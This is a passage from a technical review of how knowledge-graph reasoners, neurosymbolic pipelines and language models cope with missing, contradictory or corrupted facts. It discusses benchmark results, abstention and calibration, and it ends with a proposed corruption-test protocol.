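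If this is right, R-GCN's steady scores mean that it ranks false triples about as highly as true ones. This could easily happen if it calculates its vectors from the noisy test graph, since a false link makes two individuals neighbours. Loesch and colleagues instead argue that R-GCN stays stable because it can identify noisy triples that don't match the patterns it has learned. But if the false triples were test questions, identifying them would have lowered its score. The code is public, so anyone could settle the matter by scoring the original questions separately.

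The individual scores also need some caution. For OWL2Vec\* on the clean Family data, the paper reports an MRR of 0.562 and a correct answer in first place in 62.1% of cases. These figures are inconsistent, because each first place counts as 1 in the average, so the MRR must be at least 0.621. Loesch and colleagues now describe NSORN as a "first-step" framework, after a reviewer asked them to soften their claims, which seems about right.

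### Opponents and reference answers

The four studies differ in almost everything except where their correct answers came from, which was always a symbolic reasoner working on undamaged data.

| Study | Damage | Source of the correct answers | Symbolic opponent on damaged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makni and Hendler | swapped types and relations | Jena | Jena |
| Kamdem Teyou and colleagues (EBR) | deletions, false axioms | Fast Instance Checker, for the lists of individuals | Pellet and three similar reasoners, Fast Instance Checker, Structural reasoner |
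| Kouagou and colleagues (NIR) | deletions | Pellet | Pellet |
| Loesch and colleagues (NSORN) | three kinds of false facts | Pellet | none |

This is a sensible way to get thousands of answers with little effort, but a learned reasoner gets no credit for being right about something that the original data left out. Makni and Hendler's network concluded that Big Ben is a historic place, which didn't follow from anything in its DBpedia graph, and the test counted this as an error. A reviewer of NSORN raised the related problem that a random "false" triple may be a true one that nobody had recorded. Loesch and colleagues responded by adding the pizza data, which a program generates to fit the ontology.

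The choice of symbolic reasoner for comparison made an even bigger difference. Against Jena on errors that change its conclusions, or Pellet on contradictory data, any learned reasoner wins, however poor, because the symbolic score is zero or missing from the start. Only Kamdem Teyou and colleagues included symbolic programs that could realistically compete, and the results were close.

A reviewer asked Loesch and colleagues to add a purely symbolic reasoner. They replied that this was impractical because the search space is too large and the noise makes the ontologies inconsistent. Size can't have been much of an obstacle, since each ontology has fewer than 3,000 axioms and Pellet had already processed the clean versions. Inconsistency is a good reason to leave out Pellet, but not the Fast Instance Checker, which is partly meant for inconsistent data. They could also have tried reasoning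 only from the facts that take part in no conflict (the IAR semantics), at least on ontologies this small.

SDType, an older statistical method, can also address wrong types by combining evidence from an individual's links to infer its type. If most things that appear as somebody's location are places, then a new location is probably a place, even if its entry lists another type. Makni and Hendler discuss SDType but didn't run it on their damaged data, although three of their five swaps introduced wrong types.

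None of the studies has a baseline for stability either. A program that ignored the test data and always ranked the classes by how common they were in training would get the same score on the original questions no matter how much noise was added. If most individuals belong to a few common classes, that score might not be low. A stable score therefore means little until we know that the reasoner does better than this program on the clean data and that the damage affected the facts behind the questions.

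OWL2Bench includes test questions whose answers stay the same however many false facts a tester adds. In its ontology, everyone knows themselves, so the answer to whether Alice knows Alice is always yes. Loesch and colleagues acknowledge that such questions can hide the effect of noise. Makni and Hendler distinguish errors that change the conclusions from errors that don't, and testers could address this problem by applying that distinction to each question. They could run the symbolic reasoner on the data before and after the damage and report separate scores for the questions whose answers changed. On contradictory data, where Pellet stops, they could use a simpler checker for the second run.

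## Do language models notice missing and contradictory facts?

The RRN works for only one ontology, but a language model such as GPT-5.2 can take the facts and rules as ordinary text or look them up in a knowledge graph as it works. Unlike the RRN, it can also output a refusal to answer, a request for a missing fact, or a statement that two facts clash.

A language model also stores claims from the text it was trained on. If a tester deletes Marie Curie's birthplace from a knowledge graph, the model may still answer "Warsaw" from memory. This helps when the stored claim is true, but it does harm when the user wants an answer based only on the supplied facts. Some testers therefore use made-up words, so that the model has no stored claims to draw on.

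The published tests mostly cover models smaller or older than the strongest ones available in December 2026, so their scores may understate what current models can do.

### One tax case, damaged in two ways

*Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) tested six models on short US tax cases. In one, Alice and Bob married in February 2017 and file separately. Alice earned $39,212 that year and Bob had no income. The prompt contains the relevant law, and the model must answer with Alice's tax, or with "null" if the facts don't determine it.

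The base amounts in the US tax code give the correct answer, $6,621. Alice deducts $3,000 and two exemptions of $2,000 each, leaving $32,212 of taxable income. She pays 15% on the first $18,450 and 28% on the rest, or $2,767.50 + $3,853.36 = $6,620.86.

For the missing-fact version, the researchers replaced the amount with "Alice had income". For the contradictory version, they restored the amount and added "Alice and Bob file jointly in 2017", but kept the statement that the two file separately. On a joint return the first deduction doubles to $6,000, and the remaining $29,212 all falls in the 15% band, so the tax would be $4,382. The contradictory facts therefore support two answers that differ by more than $2,000.

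Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, sort responses to a missing premise into five kinds. Here they are for Alice's case, from best to worst in their ranking, with the contradictory version added:

| Response | Income missing | Contradictory filing status |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "How much did Alice earn?" | "Did they file jointly or separately?" |
| Conditional answer | 0.28 × income − $4,358.50, for incomes from $25,450 to $51,575 | $6,621 if separately, $4,382 if jointly |
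| Refusal | null | null |
| Stated assumption | "Assuming she earned $40,000, $6,842" | "Assuming they filed separately, $6,621" |
| Silent guess | $0 | $6,621 |

Sadowski and Chudziak accept only a number or "null" as an answer, so "null" is the ideal answer both when the income is missing and when the filing status is contradictory. GPT-5 mini returned "null" for the missing income but $6,621 for the contradictory filing status.

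This was typical. The next table gives the September 2026 results for 91 intact cases, 78 with a missing number and 108 with a contradiction. For the last column, the researchers asked the same model to check the facts instead of calculating the tax.

| Model | Intact: correct within 10% | Missing number: "null" | Contradiction: "null" | Contradiction: original answer | Contradiction found when checking |
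|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 64.5% | 1.2% | 74.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 27.4% | 14.8% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 92.3% | 4.6% | 76.2% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7% | 59.8% | 7.4% | 22.5% | 68.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 85.0% | 43.2% | 7.4% | 77.2% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did badly even on intact cases, perhaps because they had to return a single number without working through the arithmetic first. Their refusals are hard to interpret, since Claude Sonnet also refused 16.5% of the intact cases.

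The models handled missing facts much better than contradictory ones, but the two tests aren't quite comparable because the missing facts were all numbers and the contradictions concerned categories such as marital status. A calculation with a missing number lacks a value it needs, while contradictory facts still provide a usable value at every step.

### Why models answer when a premise is missing

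Some models often returned an amount even when a number was missing. Qwen3.7-Plus answered $0 in up to 47% of these cases. This mistake is particularly bad because some people really do owe nothing, so a program that reads the answer can't distinguish a mistaken $0 from a correct one.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 20 models on 20 datasets in *AbstentionBench*. They found that extra training to reason at length before answering reduced, by 24% on average, how often models declined to answer unanswerable questions.

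These models sometimes notice that a premise is missing. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a premise was missing. They often identified the gap early, but then returned to the question and tried to guess what the user meant. In about 20% of the failures on such problems in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025), the model had already written in its reasoning that it should ask for more information.

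Training is a likely cause of models' failure to notice missing facts. Tong and colleagues further trained a version of Qwen3-8B on complete problems, rewarding only correct final answers, and its score on their 274 problems with missing premises fell from 22.8 to 8.7. When they instead made about 30% of the training problems incomplete and rewarded the better responses in the first table, the score was 51.7. This model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was only slightly lower, at 91.5% compared with 93.9% for the model trained only on complete problems.

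Part of that gain may come from the model learning to fit the scoring, because the training reward and the test score use the same five categories. Scores on two outside collections of unanswerable problems rose by similar amounts, but the researchers scored those the same way. The fall from 22.8 to 8.7 is harder to explain this way, and it fits what Kirichenko and colleagues found across many models.

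A prompt can also encourage refusals. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) uses a prompt that warns the model that information may be missing and tells it to stop and answer "I don't know" if its reasoning depends on an unstated value. Adding this warning to every question would probably cause some unnecessary refusals too.

Accuracy alone may not show whether a model noticed that a fact was missing. *RealFin* (2026), which removes premises from finance questions, describes how a model may make a default assumption without saying so and choose one of the listed answers. If the assumption matches the deleted premise, the original answer key marks the choice as correct, although the remaining facts don't support it.

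Artificial deletions may also be easier to recognise than real omissions. A sum is obviously incomplete without one of its numbers, but a client's description can still look complete when they have forgotten to mention a second job. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026), which trains models to ask for missing conditions in mathematics problems, acknowledges that its deletions cover a narrow range of cases.

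### Deleting triples from a knowledge graph

To test question answering over a knowledge graph with missing facts, researchers usually remove some of the triples and keep the question and expected answer unchanged. *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1,050 questions, removing up to 30% of the triples supplied with each.

Suppose the question is where the discoverer of polonium was born. The graph contains three facts: Marie Curie discovered polonium, she was born in Warsaw, and polonium is named after Poland. Deleting her birthplace removes a fact directly connected to the answer. The origin of polonium's name could also be deleted, but the answer doesn't depend on it.

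The effect of deleting triples depended heavily on where they were in the graph. Qwen2.5-14B, given the triples as text, had an F1 of 90.0 out of 100 with the full graph. It lost 6.7 points when Wang and colleagues deleted triples at random and 17.0 when they deleted those closest to the answer. All 13 systems lost the most from deletions near the answer, between 10.3 and 21.3 points. A trained network called NSM gained 24.1 points when the researchers deleted triples that mention the question's subject but not the answer, presumably because those triples had been a distraction.

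Networks trained for this task lost about 12 points near the answer, while language models working directly from the triples lost 13 to 21. The language models generally started from higher scores, so this is only weak evidence that the trained networks are more robust. GoG, an agent that uses its language model as a second source of facts, lost 19.8 points, only slightly less than the 21.3 that the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, lost without the agent.

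These scores don't show whether a model detected that a triple was missing. The expected answer is still "Warsaw" after the deletion, so a model gets no credit for correctly reporting that the graph doesn't contain the birthplace, but full credit for answering "Warsaw", whether from memory or through a remaining triple.

*When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) distinguishes correct guesses from supported ones. It uses question sets in which 20% or 40% of the critical triples are missing and lets systems fill the gaps. It checks each new triple against the deleted ones and separately checks whether a Wikipedia passage supports it. A triple that passes only the first check is correct, but the user has no way to confirm it.

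A link predictor can also fill gaps without relying on the language model's memory. In *Explore-over-Graph*, El Khatib and Difallah (2026) use a link predictor to suggest missing individuals and a language model to choose among them. They report that this consistently beat comparable methods on incomplete graphs, whichever language model they used. They conclude that a stronger language model alone does not make up for missing triples.

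### Contradictions: silent choices and explicit checks

In the tax test, the four models that were accurate on intact cases gave the original answer to 63% to 76% of the contradictory ones, choosing one of the two facts without telling the user. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz's conflict test would have counted keeping the original fact as a success. Sadowski and Chudziak count it as a failure, which is more reasonable here because nothing in Alice's case shows which filing status is true.

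The same four models found 75% to 83% of the contradictions when their only task was to check the facts. When asked to check Alice's case, GPT-5 mini reported that the facts listed the couple as filing both jointly and separately. So these models can usually find the contradiction but rarely report it while solving the problem.

Sadowski and Chudziak added a step in which the model checks for contradictions, much like checking a knowledge base for consistency before querying it. Whenever the model reported a contradiction, they replaced the tax figure with "null". This raised correct refusals on contradictory cases to between 71% and 83% across all six models and lowered accuracy on intact cases by at most 5.1 percentage points.

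The check doesn't work as a general test of whether the facts are adequate. On intact cases, the models reported a *missing* fact 80% of the time, because a strict reader could always ask for more, such as the taxpayer's age. The models were also worse at finding conflicts about dependants, and the four accurate models found only 30% to 59% of them. Some of these conflicts may not be real contradictions, since a child who doesn't live with a taxpayer may not legally be a dependant.

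Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested contradictions that a model can find only by reasoning. Their prompts use random labels, written here as X₀ to X₅:

1. If X₀ then X₁, if X₁ then X₂, and so on up to X₅.
2. X₀ is true.
3. X₂ is false.
4. Is X₅ true? Answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate".

The first two lines imply that X₂ is true, which contradicts the third. The expected answer is "Indeterminate". The typical wrong answer is "True", which results from following the chain to its end.

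All 16 models had freely available weights and were small enough to run on a single home graphics card. Without contradictions, most could follow a 128-step chain almost perfectly. With one contradiction in a five-step chain, six of the seven models that answer directly never gave the expected answer, and the seventh gave it once in 320 attempts. The nine reasoning models gave it between 7.5% and 72.5% of the time, with gpt-oss:20b among the best. Some did better when the contradiction came just before the question, and others did better when it came first.

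These scores probably exaggerate the weakness. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't tell the models to use "Indeterminate" for contradictions. The expected answer matches the cautious AR semantics, because one repair drops "X₀ is true" and then nothing implies X₅. But "True" is correct under brave semantics, and a simple rule-applying program would return it. In classical logic, both "True" and "False" follow from a contradiction.

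*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by telling the model that it may point out an inconsistency. Its 380 problems describe impossible arrangements of places on a map. GPT-4o, which answers directly, reported the inconsistency in 15% of them, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini reported it in 58% and 99%. By June 2025, then, a reasoning model could report inconsistencies almost perfectly if the prompt mentioned the possibility, at least on problems of this kind. GPT-4o's result suggests that a clearer prompt isn't enough for every model.

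Researchers don't agree on the right answer to contradictory premises either. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) adds facts that contradict what the rules imply and labels every query "False". The answer "Indeterminate", which is correct in the test by Islam and colleagues, is therefore wrong here.

### When one source is more reliable

A contradiction is easier to settle if the prompt ranks the sources by reliability. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) includes such cases in a test of how models revise conclusions as new facts arrive. For example, a model might be told that Expert A is generally more reliable than Expert B. If the two contradict each other, the model should accept A's claim, whichever expert spoke first.

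Other questions in the test use rules with exceptions. For example, tools are generally made of titanium and the Zibber is a tool, so it is probably made of titanium. A later message then describes the Zibber as an exception. The names are invented so that models can't answer from memory.

GPT-5.1 answered 64% of the easier questions about such rules correctly and 55% of the harder ones. These scores cover ranked sources, exceptions and irrelevant facts together, so they don't show how often the model followed the ranking.

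Sadhu and colleagues also tested models on updates that should overturn a conclusion the model had just accepted. GPT-5.1 gave the expected answer after 3.5% of these updates and GPT-5-mini after 20.3%. Qwen3-32B did so after 30.7% when it answered directly and 87.3% when it could reason first. The researchers interpret the failures as confirmation bias, a tendency to resist evidence against one's current belief.

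That may be too harsh on some of the models. GPT-5-mini correctly classified 95.4% of the same updates as weakening the conclusion, and it is consistent to think a conclusion has become weaker and still accept it. The expected answer is also debatable when the update describes an exception. If the Zibber is an exception to the rule about tools, it may or may not be made of titanium, so "unknown" is a sensible answer, but the test treats exceptions and outright denials alike. Still, the large difference between the two versions of Qwen3-32B is good evidence that reasoning before answering helps with updates like these.

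### Translating the text for a solver

Another approach uses the language model only to translate and leaves the deduction to a symbolic program. In the LINC pipeline, the model translates each premise and the proposed conclusion into formal logic. The program Prover9 then looks for a proof, and the pipeline answers "True", "False" or "Uncertain". LINC does this for ten translations and takes the majority answer, ignoring translations that Prover9 can't parse.

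*Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann, 2025) tests LINC on 81 problems in two versions. The second version swaps nouns so that the premises sound implausible but the logic stays the same. A model that relies on its stored beliefs should do worse on this version. Each cell below gives accuracy before and after the swap.

| Language model | Answers directly | Reasons step by step | LINC |
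|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 85% → 44% | 88% → 62% | 60% → 57% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 65% | 88% → 86% | 67% → 67% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93% → 81% | 89% → 90% | 70% → 74% |
| Gemma3 12B | 90% → 73% | 93% → 90% | 69% → 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% → 48% | 93% → 73% | 60% → 56% |

LINC's accuracy hardly changed, so Bansal and colleagues call it more robust. But step-by-step reasoning was more accurate with every model, even after the swap, so a user who only wants correct answers would have no reason to choose LINC on these problems. The three larger or newer models in the table also lost little or no accuracy when they reasoned step by step, so the solver's advantage in stability may shrink as language models improve.

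The swap didn't remove any facts or add contradictions. How a pipeline handles such damage depends on both the translation and the solver:

| Premises in the text | Translation | Result | Source of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A needed premise is missing | accurate | "Uncertain" | none, since this is the correct answer |
| "Rex is a cute dog. All dogs bark." | "CuteDog" and "Dog" as unrelated classes | "Uncertain" when asked if Rex barks | translation |
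| A contradiction | accurate | a proof of any conclusion and of its negation | solver |
| Alice files jointly and separately | two classes, with no rule that they exclude each other | an ordinary answer, without a warning | translation |

The solver thus gives the pipeline the strengths and weaknesses of a classical reasoner. If the pipeline tries to prove the conclusion first and stops when it succeeds, it will answer "True" to every question about contradictory premises.

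Translating text into logic can lose facts that the text contains or hide a real contradiction. Bansal and colleagues found that mismatched names such as "CuteDog" and "Dog" led LINC to answer "Uncertain" when the text determined the answer. Users who see "Uncertain" therefore don't know whether a fact is missing from their data or only from the translation. When the language models worked alone, they too often answered "True" or "False" when the premises didn't determine the answer.

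Some translation errors are easy to detect because Prover9 rejects the translation. It rejected 341 of 2,040 translations on a larger set of problems, often because of a missing bracket or because "likes" had two arguments in one premise and one in another. In preliminary tests, Bansal and colleagues sent Prover9's error messages back to the language model for correction. More translations then ran, but accuracy fell because more of them had the wrong meaning.

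Asking the language model to explain each translation before writing it worked better. This raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on the larger set from 58% to 67%, still below the 71% the model achieved by reasoning step by step without a solver.

A pipeline can also learn to recognise contradictions. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains a small language model to use Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of statements can all be true. Like Pellet, the model tests a claim by adding its negation to the premises, but it also tries adding the claim itself. If neither is consistent with the premises, the premises contradict each other. In one example with 12 facts and 12 rules, the trained model found that a person could be neither huge nor not huge, checked the premises on their own, and correctly reported a contradiction. This shows that the method works, but one example is not enough to judge how reliably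 the model uses it.

The translation can also include priorities between rules. In *LOGicalThought* (2025), a language model explicitly states that the rule for penguins overrides the rule for birds. The solver then applies this ranking every time, whereas a language model may not apply it consistently through a long conversation. If the translation omits or reverses the ranking, the solver will consistently get the answer wrong.

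A language model's stored beliefs can even help find wrong facts that cause no conflict. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) combines a paraconsistent reasoner with a language model. Its drug safety example contains 28 rules, some of them deliberately false, and 200 facts. The reasoner draws conclusions, and GPT-4o compares each with what it learned in training. This can reveal a false rule even if nothing else in the knowledge base contradicts it. But GPT-4o may also contradict a true rule that is based on research published after its training.

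## What do corruption tests show about reliability?

A corruption test measures how often a reasoner is right on a sample of damaged cases. Someone who wants to rely on the reasoner needs to know how it will do on damage the testers didn't try.

### Five hundred cases and one trained network

Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz damaged one fact in each of 500 DBpedia samples and 500 Claros samples. If they had happened to pick other facts, their percentages would have been slightly different. A 95% confidence interval shows roughly how large this effect is. If a tester repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the network's true success rate on damage of that kind. For a success rate p on n independent cases, the interval extends on either side of p by about

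1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For deleted facts on DBpedia, p is 0.338 and n is 500, which gives 0.041, or 4.1 percentage points.

| Test | Dataset | Successes out of 500 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted fact | DBpedia | 169 | 33.8% ± 4.1 | 29.7% to 37.9% |
| Deleted fact | Claros | 192 | 38.4% ± 4.3 | 34.1% to 42.7% |
| Added negation | DBpedia | 442 | 88.4% ± 2.8 | 85.6% to 91.2% |
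| Added negation | Claros | 481 | 96.2% ± 1.7 | 94.5% to 97.9% |

These intervals are narrow enough for the overall results, but 500 cases are too few for finer breakdowns, such as results by relation. The DBpedia data has 518 relations, so the deleted facts averaged less than one per relation. If 20 of the deleted facts were birthplaces and the network recovered 7 of them, its recovery rate for birthplaces would be 35%, give or take 21 points.

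The test could have used more deletions. An interval of one point either way on DBpedia requires about 8,600, and the test samples contain about 315,300 stated facts. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz's code took about 20 seconds to process a DBpedia sample, so 8,600 runs would have taken about two days. Deletions from the same sample aren't fully independent, because they share most of their surrounding facts. The tester should therefore calculate one success rate per sample and base the interval on how much those rates vary.

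The intervals also apply only to the networks that Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz trained. For each version of the countries data, they trained 20 networks and combined the results. They don't report repeated training for DBpedia or Claros.

In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) found that retraining a link predictor with a different random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, often changed its top predictions but hardly affected its average score. They tested seven kinds of link predictor with five seeds each. Changing only the starting parameters, or only the order of the training triples, caused about as much disagreement as changing everything at once. Letting several models vote helped only a little.

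Méroué and colleagues illustrate the problem with three equally accurate models that predict which diseases the drug ribavirin treats. The first model's top two answers are hepatitis and bronchitis, the second's are asthma and bronchitis, and the third's are anaemia and botulism. A laboratory that tested a model's top two predictions would spend money on different diseases depending on the seed.

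They didn't test the RRN, but its training involves similar random choices. Two RRNs could each recover 169 of the same 500 facts, giving both a score of 33.8%. They might recover exactly the same facts, but if their successes were unrelated, they would have only about 57 in common.

### What an average hides

Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz considered their most important result to be that no total accuracy fell by more than 0.9 (presumably percentage points) on the damaged data. According to their preprint, the 500 DBpedia test samples have about 430,000 queries about inferable relations, or 860 per sample. A fall of 0.9 points is 7.7 queries per sample, so one damaged fact could have changed up to eight answers in an average sample.

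Eight is more than one fact would normally affect. An average DBpedia test sample has about 630 stated facts and 125 true relations that follow from them. If each of these relations depends on two stated facts, deleting a random fact removes the support for 125 × 2 / 630, or about 0.4 of them. The network could get every such relation wrong and its accuracy would fall by only 0.05 points. The reported limit is therefore far too loose to show whether conclusions survived the loss of a fact they depended on. (The journal article describes a way of making false triples that would give only about 250 queries per sample. The limit would then be about two answers, which is still too loose.)

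The same dilution affects any average over mostly unaffected queries, because the overall fall is the share of queries affected multiplied by the average fall among them. A loss of 0.9 points could mean that the network became slightly less accurate on all queries, or that its accuracy fell from 95% to 5% on 1% of queries.

A tester should therefore report separate scores for the damaged fact, for queries whose answers depend on it, and for unrelated queries. The score on dependent queries shows whether the reasoner can use a fact it has recovered. If it guesses that Mary is in the kitchen, it should also place her apple there. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz write that the RRN's guesses do affect its other inferences, but they give no figures. The score on unrelated queries shows whether the damage spreads, as it does when a contradiction stops a classical reasoner.

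The effect of corrupting facts on a language model's answers depends on which facts are corrupted, as Wang and colleagues also found. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six models questions, each with 50 Wikidata triples. Replacing about half of the triples with unrelated ones, while keeping those needed for the answer, changed F1 by 0.003, with an interval from −0.019 to 0.031. When Canedo replaced the needed triples as well, F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.231.

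If a question needs two of its 50 triples, replacing one triple at random removes a needed one only 4% of the time. Such a test would therefore mostly measure how well a reasoner tolerates irrelevant material. Canedo's replacements were also off-topic rather than misleading. A false triple about the subject of the question could do more harm.

### Random, systematic and deliberate damage

Real errors often share a cause. A program that misreads one column of a table will get every row wrong, and the single Wikidata entry for "gene" led to thousands of violations. Shared causes are a problem for any reasoner that relies on surrounding facts. If one triple wrongly places Mary in the garden, the apple and the cup she is holding are still recorded in the kitchen, which is evidence against the error. That evidence disappears if the same faulty program moves all three to the garden. A network could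 therefore do well on single random errors and still fail on errors that share a cause.

Loesch and colleagues argue that many real errors come from confusion about meaning rather than random corruption. *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026), which tests how well programs retrieve facts from flawed knowledge graphs, imitates such confusion in three ways:

- It replaces a specific relation with a vague one, so that "Mary is in the kitchen" becomes "Mary is related to the kitchen".
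- It replaces one end of a triple with something of the same type if types are available, such as another room.
- It swaps a relation for an opposite or incompatible one, such as "parent" for "child".

The kind of damage can matter as much as the amount. In *Is Architectural Complexity Overrated?* (2025), the link predictor TransE lost 61% of its score when the researchers added random triples and 75% when they swapped relations. A newer model, RelatE, lost 21% when they deleted triples. A single robustness score would depend heavily on the mix of damage the tester chose.

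Random corruption can also make a model look more robust than it is. *DrKGC* (2025) combines a language model with a knowledge graph to predict missing triples. The researchers replaced 20% of the training triples in WN18RR, a graph of relations between English words, with random false ones. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of the correct answers fell by only 7.9%, which they take as a sign of robustness.

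Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMAtKGE*, started with test triples that four link predictors had all ranked first. For each test triple, they deleted one training triple, either a random one or one that a language model had picked as important. The table gives the MRR after the deletions on WN18RR and on FB15k-237, a more densely connected graph of general facts.

| Link predictor | WN18RR, random | WN18RR, chosen | FB15k-237, random | FB15k-237, chosen |
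|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvE | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| DistMult | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| ComplEx | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| TransE | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

Every model started with a perfect score of 1 because of how the researchers selected the triples. Retraining alone may therefore explain some of the fall after random deletions, given what Méroué and colleagues found about seeds. But retraining can't explain the difference between random and chosen deletions on WN18RR, which is very large for three of the four models. The difference is much smaller on FB15k-237. Li and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's richer connections, which leave more evidence for a triple after one deletion.

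A few well-chosen changes can do far more harm than many random ones, especially where each fact has little other support. An attacker could exploit this in any knowledge base that strangers can edit, and an editor could do similar harm by accidentally deleting a crucial triple.

### Knowing when not to answer

A reasoner that can't repair corrupted data is still useful if it marks which answers are doubtful. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz scored only the RRN's yes-or-no answers, so their results don't show whether its confidence was lower on wrong answers.

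Shihab and colleagues checked whether their program was calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. Calibration alone doesn't make a program useful. If half of the queried triples are true, a program that returns 50% for every query is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish true triples from false ones.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and usefulness. It is the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a true triple and 0 for a false one, and lower scores are better. Suppose 60% of the triples in some group are true and a network's output doesn't separate the true ones from the false ones. If the network rates them all at 60%, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it rates them all at 95%, its overconfidence worsens the expected score to 0.36.

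Training affects calibration. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that language models often become less calibrated when training rewards only correct answers, because a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. Adding a Brier score to the reward improved both accuracy and calibration. The RRN's error measure also penalises overconfidence, but training on DBpedia and Claros pushed the probabilities of unsettled triples, such as deleted facts, towards 0. If most of the 331 deleted DBpedia facts that the RRN rejected had probabilities below 5%, a user could not have found the gaps by looking for uncertain answers.

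A calibrated reasoner can use selective answering, where it answers only when its confidence is above a cut-off. The tester then reports the share of queries the reasoner answered and its accuracy on those. Raising the cut-off usually improves accuracy but leaves more queries unanswered.

Another option is to return several candidates, such as "the kitchen or the bedroom". *Conformal Path Reasoning* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about knowledge graphs, using conformal prediction. In simplified form, the program takes questions with known answers and finds a cut-off score that would include the right answer 90% of the time. For a new question, it returns every candidate above that cut-off.

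Conformal prediction can guarantee that the returned set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time on average, but only if the calibration questions and the new questions are exchangeable, which roughly means they could have come from the same pool. Lin and colleagues found that earlier methods for knowledge graphs lost this guarantee because their calibration was invalid. A new kind of damage to the data can also break the guarantee, because questions about the newly damaged data no longer come from the same pool.

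### What a wrong answer costs

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examines ten popular tests of language models and finds that nine of them grade answers only as right or wrong. Under such grading, "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake, so a model should always guess. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability c can then expect

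c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering, which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The paper gives 2 for t = 0.75, which doesn't fit its formula.)

The size of the penalty can reverse a comparison between reasoners. Here are three invented ones, each with 100 queries about damaged data:

| Reasoner (invented) | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 9 |
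|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 80 | 20 | 0 | 60 | −100 |
| Always stops | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstains when unsure | 57 | 3 | 40 | 54 | 30 |

With a penalty of 1 per mistake, which might suit a quiz app, answering everything scores best. With a penalty of 9, which might suit a database of drug interactions, the reasoner that abstains when unsure scores best, and always answering scores worse than never answering. Above a penalty of 19, even the cautious reasoner loses more points on its three mistakes than it gains from its 57 right answers, so never answering would score best.

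The first and third reasoners could be the same network with different cut-offs. Of the 40 queries that only the first one answers, it gets 23 right, or 57.5%. Those answers are worth giving if the user requires 50% confidence but not if the user requires 90%. A network that is given the required confidence can adjust its cut-off to match, so it makes little sense to rank reasoners without stating the penalty for an error.

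Not answering can also create work, because a person may have to look up the answer. If each unanswered query lost a point for this reason, a reasoner that never answers would score −100. That is no better than always answering when the penalty for a mistake is 9 points.

### A test protocol

A better corruption test could use the same kind of DBpedia samples as Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz, and proceed as follows:

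1. Use a symbolic reasoner to work out what follows from each clean sample. Have people check a few hundred stated facts against outside sources to estimate how many of the reference answers are wrong.
2. Make damaged copies with one kind of damage each, at several levels, such as a single fact, 1%, 10% and 25% of the facts.
3. Train at least five networks with different seeds, and run each with the facts in several orders.
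4. Choose all cut-offs on separate damaged samples before the test starts.
5. Give every reasoner the same copies, queries and background information.

The damage should include at least these kinds:

| Damage | Example | What the reasoner should do |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a random fact that nothing else entails | Mary's location | recover it or abstain |
| Delete a related group of facts | every location from one source | recover them or abstain |
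| Add a plausible false fact without a conflict | a wrong location for the pear | reject it or abstain |
| Add a false fact that breaks a constraint | Mary is also in the bedroom | keep the kitchen, reject the bedroom |
| Add a negation, false in half of the cases and true in the other half | "Mary is not in the kitchen" | accept whichever statement is true |
| Reverse a relation or make it vague | "the apple holds Mary" | reject the altered fact, keep the original conclusions |
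| Delete the fact that matters most to a query | the only triple linking Mary and the apple | recover the answer or abstain |

The true negations in the fifth row provide the reverse test, which a program that simply deletes negations would fail. For the last row, the tester should use a model that isn't taking part to pick the facts, so that no participant has an advantage.

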